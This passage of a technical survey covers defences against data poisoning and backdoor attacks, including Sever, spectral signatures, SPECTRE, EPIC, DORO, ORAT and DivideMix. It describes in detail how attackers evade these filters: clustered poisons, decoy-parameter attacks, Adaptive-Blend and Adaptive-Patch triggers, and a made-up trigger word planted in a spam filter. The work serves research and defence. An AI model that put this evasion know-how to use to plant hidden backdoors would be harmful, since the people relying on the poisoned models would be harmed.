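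The guarantee needs a condition on the clean examples. At every possible setting of the parameters, their gradients must have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and their average must lie within $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the true average gradient. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a point where the slope of the true average loss is at most

$$\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

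where $\gamma$ is the precision of the underlying training method. The number of parameters does not appear. This holds even in the strong contamination model. The proof does limit how much contamination Sever can take. It allows for the removal of up to $11\varepsilon n$ of the $n$ examples and needs two thirds of them to remain, which restricts $\varepsilon$ to about 3%.

An approximate critical point is a point where the average loss has almost no slope. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the average loss at such a point is close to the lowest possible. A deep network's loss has many critical points, and some give poor models, so the theorem guarantees much less for deep networks.

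For convex losses, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, worked out the best possible guarantee. With $d$ parameters confined to a region of width $r$, the excess of the average loss over its minimum is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$r\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{d/n}\right)$$

They give an algorithm that achieves this and prove that no algorithm can do better. The first term is the same as Sever's, so under these assumptions the damage from corruption unavoidably grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, doubling when the contamination quadruples. The newer algorithm needs less data and weaker assumptions. About $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to reduce the second term to the size of the first. Sever's sample requirement, in which Gao and colleagues corrected an error, also grows with the steepest slope that any single example's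 loss can have, which is unbounded for some ordinary distributions. Sever also needs one set of clean examples that behaves well at every setting of the parameters. The newer algorithm estimates the gradient afresh at each step, always at a point on a fine grid, so the well-behaved set can differ between grid points.

### Attacks built to pass the filters

Before Sever, the usual protection was data sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five such filters for linear classifiers. Each removes the examples with the highest value of some measure:

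- distance from the average of the class;
- distance from that average along the line that joins the two class averages;
- loss under a model trained on all the data;
- the part of the input that lies outside the main directions of variation in the data;
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

An attacker can defeat the last filter by clustering the poisons. Six identical points far from everything else each have a fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero. Koh and colleagues proved that for a two-class support vector machine (a linear classifier that penalises examples on or near the wrong side of its boundary), placing all the poisons at two distinct points makes the attack no weaker. On a training set of 4,000 emails, 3% poison would mean 60 copies of each point.

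If a small cluster of poisoned points can't sway a filter, the attacker searches for the most harmful points within the filter's limits. This search takes a lot of computation because each candidate changes the trained model. One shortcut is to choose the final model first. The attacker picks "decoy" parameters that fit the training data fairly well but do badly on the test set, then solves for poisons that would make training produce those parameters. Since the decoy is already known, the attacker can also require the poisons to have low loss under it, which defeats a filter based on loss.

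With 3% poison, these attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on a spam filter trained on Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Older attacks, which were designed without considering data filtering, failed against the same defences. Koh and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker who had the clean training data and the test set and knew the defender's procedure. They also found that stronger regularisation, which limits how far any one example can move the model, sometimes helped the attacker. It made the model less able to fit the poisoned examples as a separate small group.

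The Sever paper tests its method against Koh and colleagues' attack on the same Enron task, with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. At 1% contamination, Sever's error was 7.3% under the worst attack found, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the baselines under their own worst attacks. The error on clean data was 3%. At 3% contamination, Sever's error stayed below 7% on 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5% on the other six. In those six, the first model classified some of the poisons correctly, and a support vector machine has zero gradient on an example that it classifies correctly by a clear margin. Sever could detect these poisons only after it had removed others and refitted the model. A third round of filtering reduced the error on all six to at most 7.4%, though a defender wouldn't have known beforehand that two rounds were too few.

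The second test was a regression that predicted the activity of 4,084 candidate drug compounds from 410 features. The attackers added near-identical outliers that cancelled the correlation between the features and the outcome, so that the best fit predicted zero for every compound. With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, the baselines' ranged from 1.51 to 2.33, and the error on clean data was 1.23. Most baselines did worse than no filtering because they removed mainly good examples, which gave the outliers more weight.

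The theory doesn't fully explain these good results. The drug data had three times the contamination that the proof allows, and for Enron $d/\varepsilon$ is about 500,000 examples, over 100 times the number available. The attacks were also only partly adaptive. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned them to do the most harm to Sever but didn't require them to pass Sever's own filter, whereas Koh and colleagues had required their attacks to pass the older filters. The theorem allows for neural networks, but the experiments used only linear models.

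### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied the method to deep networks by using representations instead of gradients. Their defence trains a network on the suspect data and, for each label, takes the images' representations from one of the later layers. It subtracts their average, finds the direction of greatest variation and scores each image by its squared position along that direction. If the defender expects at most $\varepsilon n$ poisons, the defence removes the $1.5\varepsilon n$ highest-scoring images from each class and trains a new network on the rest.

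A backdoor should leave a trace in the representations because the trigger predicts the label so well. A plane with a coloured pixel, labelled "bird", shares little with real birds, so the network has to make the pixel's signal strong enough to outweigh everything that looks like a plane. The method failed on raw pixels because ordinary images vary too much for the trigger to stand out. In the network's features, however, adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031.

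Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the method must work. If clean and poisoned representations each have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and their averages are $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, it is enough that

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the poisoned share of the class. At 5%, the averages must be 11$\sigma$ apart, and at 1% more than 24$\sigma$. A smaller group of poisons has to stand out more. When the task is to estimate a mean this does no harm, because a group too small to notice is also too small to matter, but a few dozen images can be enough to plant a backdoor.

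In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each poisoned image had a wrong label and a trigger, which was either a single pixel or a small X or L shape. With 250 of these images in the training set, the network misclassified about 90% of triggered test images, while its accuracy on ordinary ones stayed normal, at 92–93%. The defence often removed every poisoned image, and retraining brought the error on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's. Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer that, on average, let them remove the most poisoned images. A defender who didn't already know which images were poisoned could not have chosen the layer this way.

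The result doesn't extend to every kind of poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) built clean-label poisons whose features resemble those of the target class, so the trigger never appears in the training images. It reports that spectral signatures, given the class to search, flagged 135 images in a class of 800 clean images and 100 poisons. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was a poison. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 15, so the poisons apparently sat closer to the middle of the class than the average clean image did. Researchers still use and adjust spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, where every attack configuration it tried reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

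### SPECTRE

The poisons may not create the direction of greatest variation. Suppose the clean images of a class vary with standard deviation 10 along one direction, perhaps the animal's pose, and 0.5 along another. If 2% of the class is poisoned and the poisons lie 5 units out in the second direction, they raise the variance along it from 0.25 to about 0.74. The variance along the first direction is still 100, so spectral signatures would rank the images by pose.

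Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, address this by rescaling the features so that clean data would have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, pose then has variance 1 and the poisoned direction about 3, so the poisons determine the top direction. The rescaling must use a robust estimate of the clean covariance, because the ordinary covariance includes the poisons and would give every direction a variance of exactly 1, so the poisoned direction would no longer stand out. Hayase and colleagues claim that the method removes the backdoor completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed.

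An independent comparison largely supports this for standard attacks. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled or otherwise poisoned images per attack. The table gives the percentage of these images that each defence removed and the attack success rate (%) after retraining. Qi and colleagues designed the last two attacks to evade detection.

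| Attack | Success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Success after | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9 | 98.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Blended image | 89.0 | 53.8 | 58.6 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Image-specific (ISSBA) | 95.3 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Image-specific (Dynamic) | 97.5 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 99.8 | 7.7 |
| Clean-label | 93.6 | 94.4 | 40.8 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
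| One source class only (TaCT) | 96.5 | 62.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 62.0 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 93.1 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

An attack can succeed even after a defence removes most of the poisons. Spectral signatures removed 88% of the Dynamic attack's poisons, leaving about 18 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 72% of the time. SPECTRE caught nearly all the poisons in the first six rows of the table and discarded only 0.2% of the clean images.

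SPECTRE has been less dependable elsewhere. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) planted triggers in the small synthetic datasets that some developers use in place of full ones. SPECTRE worked on pictures of house numbers, but it could not separate the poisons on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* considers training on data held by many separate clients. It uses a filter to estimate which clients are honest, then trains a second model from scratch on their data alone, stopping early. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that this second model does not learn the backdoor when SPECTRE is the filter.

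### Removing the separation

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both rely on the network representing poisoned and clean images of a class differently. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can remove this difference. Their attacks put the trigger on images from all classes but give only some of them the target label, leaving the rest correctly labelled. The trigger alone then no longer predicts the label, so the network has to combine it with the ordinary content of the image.

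Correctly labelled images with the trigger also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses a faint or partial trigger in training and the full one at test time. Adaptive-Blend cuts a faint overlay into 16 pieces, shows a random half of them in each poisoned image, and keeps the correct label on half of these images. Adaptive-Patch puts one of four semi-transparent patches on each poisoned image, keeps the correct label on two thirds of them, and applies two solid patches at test time. Varying the trigger also keeps the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

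SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the mislabelled poisons in the Adaptive-Blend attack and none in Adaptive-Patch. Activation Clustering and SCAn, two other defences based on clusters in the features, removed none in either case. The attack depends on both of its parts. When the correctly labelled images were left out, SPECTRE removed 67% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and the success rate fell to 9%. When the triggers were not weakened and varied, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time before the defence was applied and 33% afterwards.

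Evading detection makes the attack less effective. With no defence, Adaptive-Blend succeeds 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version, and adding more correctly labelled images lowers the rate further. The attacker must also limit the number of mislabelled poisons, because the attacks became much easier to detect at 1,000. Even the successful attacks leave some difference between poisoned and clean features. Qi and colleagues could see it by fitting a boundary with the poisons already marked, but a defender doesn't know which images are poisoned.

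Qi and colleagues urge designers to be cautious about assuming that poisoned and clean examples separate, but they do not offer a repaired detector. They point to defences that don't rely on this assumption, such as reconstructing the trigger or suppressing the poisons' influence during training, but note that earlier work had found limits in many of those too. Zhao repeats the warning in 2026, adding that a filter's performance is limited by the representation it works on and that an adaptive attacker can try to hide the cluster or attack the detector itself.

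### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, look for isolated poisons rather than the groups that Sever and spectral signatures look for. They studied clean-label attacks such as gradient matching, which alters training images slightly so that their gradients resemble the gradient of a chosen test image with the wrong label. In one case with 500 poisons and a network trained from scratch, the attack depended on only about 8% of them. Most images can't be changed enough to match the required gradient within the attacker's limit. The images that do match it drift away from the rest of their class during training, each along its own path, so their gradients end up far from those of the class and from one another.

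EPIC first trains normally for some epochs. Then, every few epochs, it picks a set of representative examples (medoids) in each class, chosen so that every example has a gradient close to that of some medoid. It assigns each example to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid that has no other example assigned to it. For speed, it uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer. Dropping the highest-loss examples instead removed fewer of the effective poisons and more clean images than EPIC did, which is further evidence against trimming for this kind of attack.

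With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. It reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack based on gradient matching, from 78.5% to 11.6%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. When the defender trained only the last layer on top of a fixed encoder, EPIC reduced the success rate of another attack, Bullseye Polytope, from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

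How much accuracy EPIC loses depends largely on how many medoids it picks. When medoids made up 10% of the data, gradient matching attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.5%. At 30%, the attack success rate fell to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. In the same test, spectral signatures left a success rate of 10%, with accuracy of 93.0%, so EPIC with 10% medoids gave clearly better protection while lowering accuracy by a further half a percentage point.

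Yang and colleagues say that their attacker knows the defence, but the poisons they tested came from existing attacks that ignore it. To evade EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisons with similar gradients, so that none is isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that making such poisons would require too much computation and perhaps weaken them, and they leave the choice of better starting images to future work. Koh and colleagues defeated the nearest-neighbour filter by clustering their poisons, but they did so for linear models, where clusters are easy to build. Their paper leaves open whether this can be done for deep networks with a reasonable amount of computation.

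EPIC also comes with a theorem about accuracy, which bounds how much dropping examples can slow the fall in training loss compared with training on the full data. The full data include the poisons, so the theorem doesn't show that the attack fails.

### Why low average loss does not exclude a backdoor

Sever's guarantee has a similar gap, and better rates can't close it. The guarantee bounds the average loss on clean data, where triggers hardly ever occur. Suppose a backdoored model and a clean model agree on every input without the trigger. If a fraction $q$ of ordinary inputs contain the trigger and the loss never exceeds $B$, their average losses differ by at most $qB$. If the yellow square appears in one photograph in a million and the maximum loss is 10, the difference is at most 0.00001. At 1% contamination, the theorem allows an error of order $0.1\,r\sigma$, which is usually far larger.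 If the trigger never occurs in clean data, the backdoored model can have the lowest possible average loss.

This is true even of linear models. An attacker could target a spam filter that has one weight per word by adding spam that contains a made-up word to the training data and labelling it legitimate. The word never appears in real mail, so its weight has no effect on the average loss there. The filter can learn to pass any message that contains the word and still satisfy the guarantee. Strong regularisation would help because it pulls unused weights towards zero. Sever also has a stronger result for sharply curved losses, which bounds how far the learned parameters are from the best ones. But for the made-up word's weight, only the regularisation provides curvature, so the bound is weak unless the regularisation is strong.

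The problem is worse in a deep network. Once the network has fitted both the clean data and the backdoor, the poisons have almost no loss and therefore almost no gradient. The Enron poisons that Sever missed in its first round were in the same position, but removing other examples exposed them. This may not happen in a deep network, which has room to keep fitting both. Tran and colleagues found that techniques from robust stochastic optimisation, the family that includes Sever, could not reliably detect backdoor examples. Ruling out a backdoor requires a guarantee about the prediction on each individual input, including inputs with the trigger. Voting among separately trained models can provide this guarantee when there are few poisons.

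## Training for the worst case when the data contain outliers

A model can have a low average loss and still fail on inputs that are rare in its training data, such as messages with a trigger or photographs taken at night. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) addresses this by minimising the worst expected loss over all distributions near the data:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le r} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

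Here $P$ is the distribution of the training data, $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $r$ limits how far the test data may differ from $P$. Some distances only allow $Q$ to reweight examples in $P$, for instance by making night photographs ten times as common. Others, such as the Wasserstein distance, also allow $Q$ to change the examples themselves, for instance by making every photograph slightly darker.

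A common reweighting version minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the highest losses. For the worst share $\alpha$ of the examples, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss that only a share $\alpha$ of the examples exceed, and the second term is the average amount by which they exceed it. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that no group making up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data can have an average loss above the CVaR. Minimising CVaR therefore limits the average loss of every such group, even when group membership is unknown.

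Outliers tend to have high losses too, so worst-case training conflicts with trimming. Suppose a model's losses on ten examples are 0.1 for each of eight ordinary ones, 2 for a rare but valid one, and 5 for a mislabelled one.

| Training objective | Value | Weight on the rare valid example | Weight on the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.78 | 10% | 10% |
| Average of the worst two (CVaR) | 3.5 | 50% | 50% |
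| Average of the lowest eight (trimming) | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Drop the highest, keep the next | 2 | 100% | 0% |

CVaR puts half the weight on a mislabelled example, and trimming gives no weight to the rare but valid one. Dropping the example with the highest loss and keeping the one with the next highest puts all the weight on the rare example, but only because the mislabelled example has the higher loss. If the two losses were swapped, the same rule would drop the rare example and train only on the mislabelled one.

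### DORO

Zhai and colleagues found this conflict in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. On its 5,049 training records, CVaR training was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs. The accuracy became stable after they removed 1,000 high-loss records, 200 at a time. This improvement doesn't prove the removed records were errors, since removing any hard examples would probably help a method that concentrates on them. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels provided better evidence, because it barely affected ordinary training but made worst-case training inaccurate and unstable again.

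Their remedy, DORO, drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses from each batch, applies CVaR or another DRO objective to the rest, and takes a gradient step. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) includes a similar filter in its method and describes it as an "optimistic" layer on top of the pessimistic one.

The theory assumes Huber's contamination model, with at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outliers, and a non-negative loss whose mean square on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$. The model that minimises the DORO objective then has a CVaR on clean data within order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\alpha$ of the best possible, and no method can improve on the factor $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Zhai and colleagues also prove that the average loss of the worst-off group is at most

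$$\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}\,,\;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the DORO objective on the contaminated data and $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group. This bound is informative only when outliers are much rarer than the group. A group with share $\alpha$ can't have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ under any model, and the second term is lower than that only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $\alpha/9$. In CelebA, a set of 162,770 training photographs of faces, the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, and DORO worked best with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5%. The second term is then about $27\sigma$, compared with $11\sigma$ for the limit that always holds. Dropping 0.5% of the data could also remove more than half of that group.

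Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on deep networks. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy on the worst of 16 groups was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with DORO. On 269,038 online comments, which a language model had to classify as toxic or not, the worst-group accuracies were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. DORO's average accuracy on the comments was 90.5%, compared with 92.0% for ordinary training. The outliers were errors already in the datasets, so these results don't show how well DORO works against an attacker.

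They also depended on information that DORO is meant to do without. Zhai and colleagues chose $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and the best epoch using a validation set that recorded each example's group. The choice of epoch matters a lot. In one set of CelebA runs, the worst group's accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across epochs. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory.

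The proofs concern the model that minimises the DORO objective, but the algorithm may not find that model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) shows how the algorithm can fail, using data like the earlier example in 10,000 dimensions. If 1% of the points lie 100 units from the clean mean in the same direction, the first estimate of the mean is off by 1 unit. The outliers' squared distance from this estimate is $99^2 = 9{,}801$, while that of a typical clean point is about 10,001, because clean points scatter in every direction. The outliers are therefore closer to the estimate than about 92% of the clean points. Dropping the farthest 1% removes clean points, keeps the outliers and makes the error slightly larger.

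### Separating corrupted training data from changed test data

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one into the other. Outliers distort it badly. If 1% of the examples lie 1,000 units from where they belong, they add 10 units to the distance. A search over distributions within 1 unit of the observed data would then miss the true distribution.

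Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, replace this distance with one that ignores the most expensive fraction $\varepsilon$ of the movement:

$$W^{\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\min_{P':\,\mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\varepsilon} W(P',Q)$$

TV is the total variation distance, so $P'$ may differ from $P$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, by any amount. Training then minimises the worst expected loss over distributions that are close to the data in this sense and also satisfy an assumption about clean data, such as a variance of at most 1 in every direction. If the loss of the best model changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the data, the excess loss is of order

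$$L\left(r+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The guarantee allows $\varepsilon$ up to 0.49. In 10,000 dimensions with 1% outliers, however, $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is 10, whereas the corresponding factor in Sever's guarantee is only $\sqrt{\varepsilon}=0.1$. If the loss depends on the data only through a few linear features, the number of features replaces $d$. The efficient version of the method requires a convex loss, which rules out deep networks, and Nietert and colleagues describe their experiments as simple regression and classification tasks.

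Li and colleagues argue that this approach protects against outliers in the test data better than against outliers in the training data. With $r=0$ and no limit on the spread of clean data, its practical version minimises the average of the *highest* $1-\varepsilon$ of the training losses. On the ten losses above, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it would drop one of the 0.1s and average the rest to get 0.86, giving the wrong label more weight than ordinary training does. But Nietert and colleagues include a limit on the spread in their definition and say that a meaningful guarantee needs one, so this objection mainly affects users who know little about their clean data. The objection that the error grows with the dimension applies either way.

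The 2025 algorithm by Li and colleagues treats the two problems separately. In their model, an adversary first corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set under the strong contamination model. Later, the test inputs shift by an average distance of at most $r$ from the clean distribution, while their labels stay the same. The model must be linear in the input, with weights $w$, and the loss must be convex with a slope of at most $\zeta$. A shift of average size $r$ can then raise the average loss by at most $r\zeta\|w\|$, and for standard losses the worst case reaches this limit. The whole problem becomes

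$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(w\cdot x,\,y)\big] + r\,\zeta\,\|w\|$$

The penalty on the weights handles the test shift. To handle the corruption, the algorithm uses a spectral filter like those described earlier to compute, at each step, an average of the inputs under changing weights. If clean inputs have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, about $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough for an error of order $\sigma\zeta\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\|w^\star\|$, where $w^\star$ is the best set of weights. The dimension $d$ doesn't appear in this error bound. The main text reports no experiments, and Li and colleagues leave non-convex losses, and therefore deep networks, to future work.

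This partly protects linear models against backdoors. For example, an attacker may have taught a spam filter to pass any message that contains a made-up word. If adding the word moves a message by a distance of at most $r$, the nearby distributions include one in which every message contains the word, and the guarantee bounds the average loss on that distribution. The penalty $r\zeta\|w\|$ provides the regularisation that such a filter needs, but it also shrinks useful weights, so protecting against larger triggers reduces accuracy.

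### Label noise and test-time attacks together

Adversarial training is also a form of worst-case training, over small changes to each input. It suffers from wrong labels in the same way, because the attack pushes the network to fit a wrong label on a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, combine it with a ranked-range loss. With $n$ losses sorted from highest to lowest, $\ell_{[1]}\ge\dots\ge\ell_{[n]}$, this loss is

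$$\frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{k}\ell_{[i]}$$

It leaves out the $m$ highest losses, which probably come from outliers, and the $n-k$ lowest, which come from examples the network already handles. For the ten losses, setting $m=1$ and $k=2$ gives 2, the loss of the valid rare case.

Each training step of the method, ORAT, has an inner attack and an outer update. The inner attack changes every image in the batch by ten steps of PGD. The outer update computes the losses on the changed images and applies

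$$\min\big\{\max(\ell-\lambda,\,0),\;\hat\lambda\big\}$$

to each one. This is flat when the loss is below $\lambda$ or above $\lambda+\hat\lambda$, so only images between the two thresholds affect the network. The step then adjusts $\lambda$ and $\hat\lambda$ by gradient as well, so that in the end they select the intended range without any sorting.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with 20% random label noise and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The CIFAR-10 network was small, and the CIFAR-100 network was a ResNet-18.

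| Test | Adversarial training, correct labels | Adversarial training, noisy labels | ORAT, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 85.5 | 57.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD (20 steps) | 33.3 | 25.5 | 27.8 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | – | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-100, no attack | 55.1 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD (20 steps) | 25.5 | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | – | 9.9 | 12.2 |

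On CIFAR-10, the gain of about two points under PGD almost disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The gain on CIFAR-100 is more reliable. Removing high-loss images before adversarial training worked less well than ORAT. On CIFAR-100 with 10% noise and a perturbation limit of 2/255, it reached 19.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 22.3% for ORAT.

The effect of noise in these experiments is surprisingly large. Randomizing 10% of the labels reduced the accuracy of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 62.2%, whereas Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached 81.9% with 40% random labels and early stopping. So some of ORAT's advantage might disappear with better-tuned baselines. Hu and colleagues tested only random or systematic label flips, not poisons, and chose $m$ and $k$ by grid search. Their bound on test error also assumes that all training examples come from the same distribution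 as the test data, but outliers by definition do not.

### Training against simulated poisons

Adversarial training can also prepare a network for poisoned training data, if the defender simulates poisons instead of test-time attacks. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, do this within each batch:

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and images to serve as targets.
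2. Give the targets a wrong label, namely the most common label among the images to poison.
3. Run a few steps of a known poisoning attack, which changes the first group slightly so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

The network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons. Geiping and colleagues mostly simulated the attack with gradient matching, using five steps instead of the 250 that a real attacker would take. The defender needs fewer steps because it can simulate the attack on the exact network being trained, which a real attacker has to guess.

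In Geiping and colleagues' tests, the real attackers knew the defence and trained their own copy of the network with it before making poisons. Gradient matching against a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch succeeded in 90% of trials without the defence and in none with it. When the defence simulated only gradient matching, it also reduced the success rate of MetaPoison, which simulates several steps of training to design its poisons, from 69.5% to 10%, and that of a hidden-trigger backdoor from 55.6% to 3.3%. These are better tests than EPIC's, which used poisons designed without taking the defence into account. But each figure comes from 20 trials, and no successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Geiping and colleagues also tried including the defence's random changes in the attacker's optimisation. This weakened the attack because it obscured the gradients, so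 a better-designed attack might still work.

The protection requires the defender to simulate poisoning in a large share of each training batch. In a test where the defender retrained only the last layer, poisoning three quarters of each batch reduced the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to 10%, but also lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6%. Poisoning half of each batch reduced the attack's success rate only to 70%. Spectral signatures stopped the attack completely in a quarter of the time and with no loss of accuracy, although Geiping and colleagues gave that filter the exact number of poisons.

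All the attacks so far, like the simulated one, changed each pixel value by a limited amount. For backdoors that use a visible patch, the defender has to guess what the patch looks like. Geiping and colleagues put a 4×4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and compared several simulations. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Patches simulated in training | Real trigger: noisy checkerboard | Real trigger: Firefox logo |
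|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| Random noise | 29.8 | 66.1 |
| Larger random noise | 33.9 | 54.5 |
| Optimised to do the most harm | 62.7 | 79.9 |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8 | 25.6 |

Training on noise patches mainly protected against noise. Searching for the most harmful patch hardly helped and took about six hours, while the other simulations usually took under 20 minutes. Training on pieces of other images worked against both triggers, but a quarter of the attacked inputs still got the attacker's label.

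### Using unlabelled data to tell rare examples from corrupt ones

DORO and ORAT work only if corrupt examples have higher losses than rare valid ones. An unlabelled dataset provides separate evidence by showing how common each kind of input is. Suppose 0.1% of photographs are taken at night. Among 1,000 labelled images, about one would be a night photograph, and it would look like an outlier, but 100,000 unlabelled images would include about 100. If a high-loss image has many close neighbours in the unlabelled set, it belongs to a real kind of input. A garbled image from a broken camera would have few or none, unless the same camera also supplied the unlabelled set or an attacker added copies of the image to it.

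Wrong labels are a harder problem because unlabelled data carry information only about $P(x)$ in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$. Suppose the one labelled night photograph is labelled "dog". The example is rare but valid if the animals in such photographs are dogs, and mislabelled if they are wolves. Both cases can produce the same labelled and unlabelled data, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them without an assumption that connects inputs to labels.

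The usual assumption is that similar inputs have the same label. A defender can use it to spot a wrong label on an ordinary daytime photograph, because many labelled neighbours have a different label. A rare valid example has few labelled neighbours that conflict with its label, and some unlabelled ones that show it is real. This difference would distinguish the two high losses in the ten-loss example even if their values were swapped, but it wouldn't help if the wrong label were on the night photograph.

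The assumption can also count against valid examples. When Geiping and colleagues looked inside their defended networks, they found that the networks assigned the target's class to poisons close to the target image, as if the poisons' given labels were noise. This defeats the attack, but a network that overrides labels this way could also override the correct label of a dog that looks like a wolf.

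Unlabelled images can still help if somebody labels a few of them. If an annotator checks ten of the 100 night photographs and all ten show dogs, the label on the original photograph is probably right.

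## Treating suspect labels as missing

Trimming discards a whole example even when only its label is wrong. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" still shows what cats look like. The alternative is to delete the suspect labels, keep the images and use semi-supervised learning to assign new ones.

### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, developed the version of this idea that much later work builds on. It trains two networks on the same data:

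1. Train both networks on all the labels for a short warm-up, 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. Compute every example's loss under each network, and fit a mixture of two bell curves to each network's losses. An example's clean probability $w$ is the probability that its loss came from the curve with the lower mean.
3. Use each network's clean probabilities to divide the data for the other network. Examples with $w$ of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled.
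4. Correct the labels that remain and guess the missing ones.
5. Train on random blends of the images, then return to step 2 for the next epoch.

Suppose the two curves are equally common, with means of 0.2 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.2. An example with loss 0.5 has a clean probability of 0.5, and one with loss 0.4 has a clean probability of 0.82. Unlike Co-teaching, DivideMix doesn't need the user to say what share of the labels is wrong, but it relies on the losses forming two groups. Under systematic noise they may not, because the network quickly becomes confident about the wrong labels too and nearly all losses fall close to zero. Li, Socher and Hoi therefore penalise confident predictions during the warm-up when the noise is systematic.

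In step 4, the corrected label for an example with stated label $y$ is

$$\bar y = w\,y + (1-w)\,p$$

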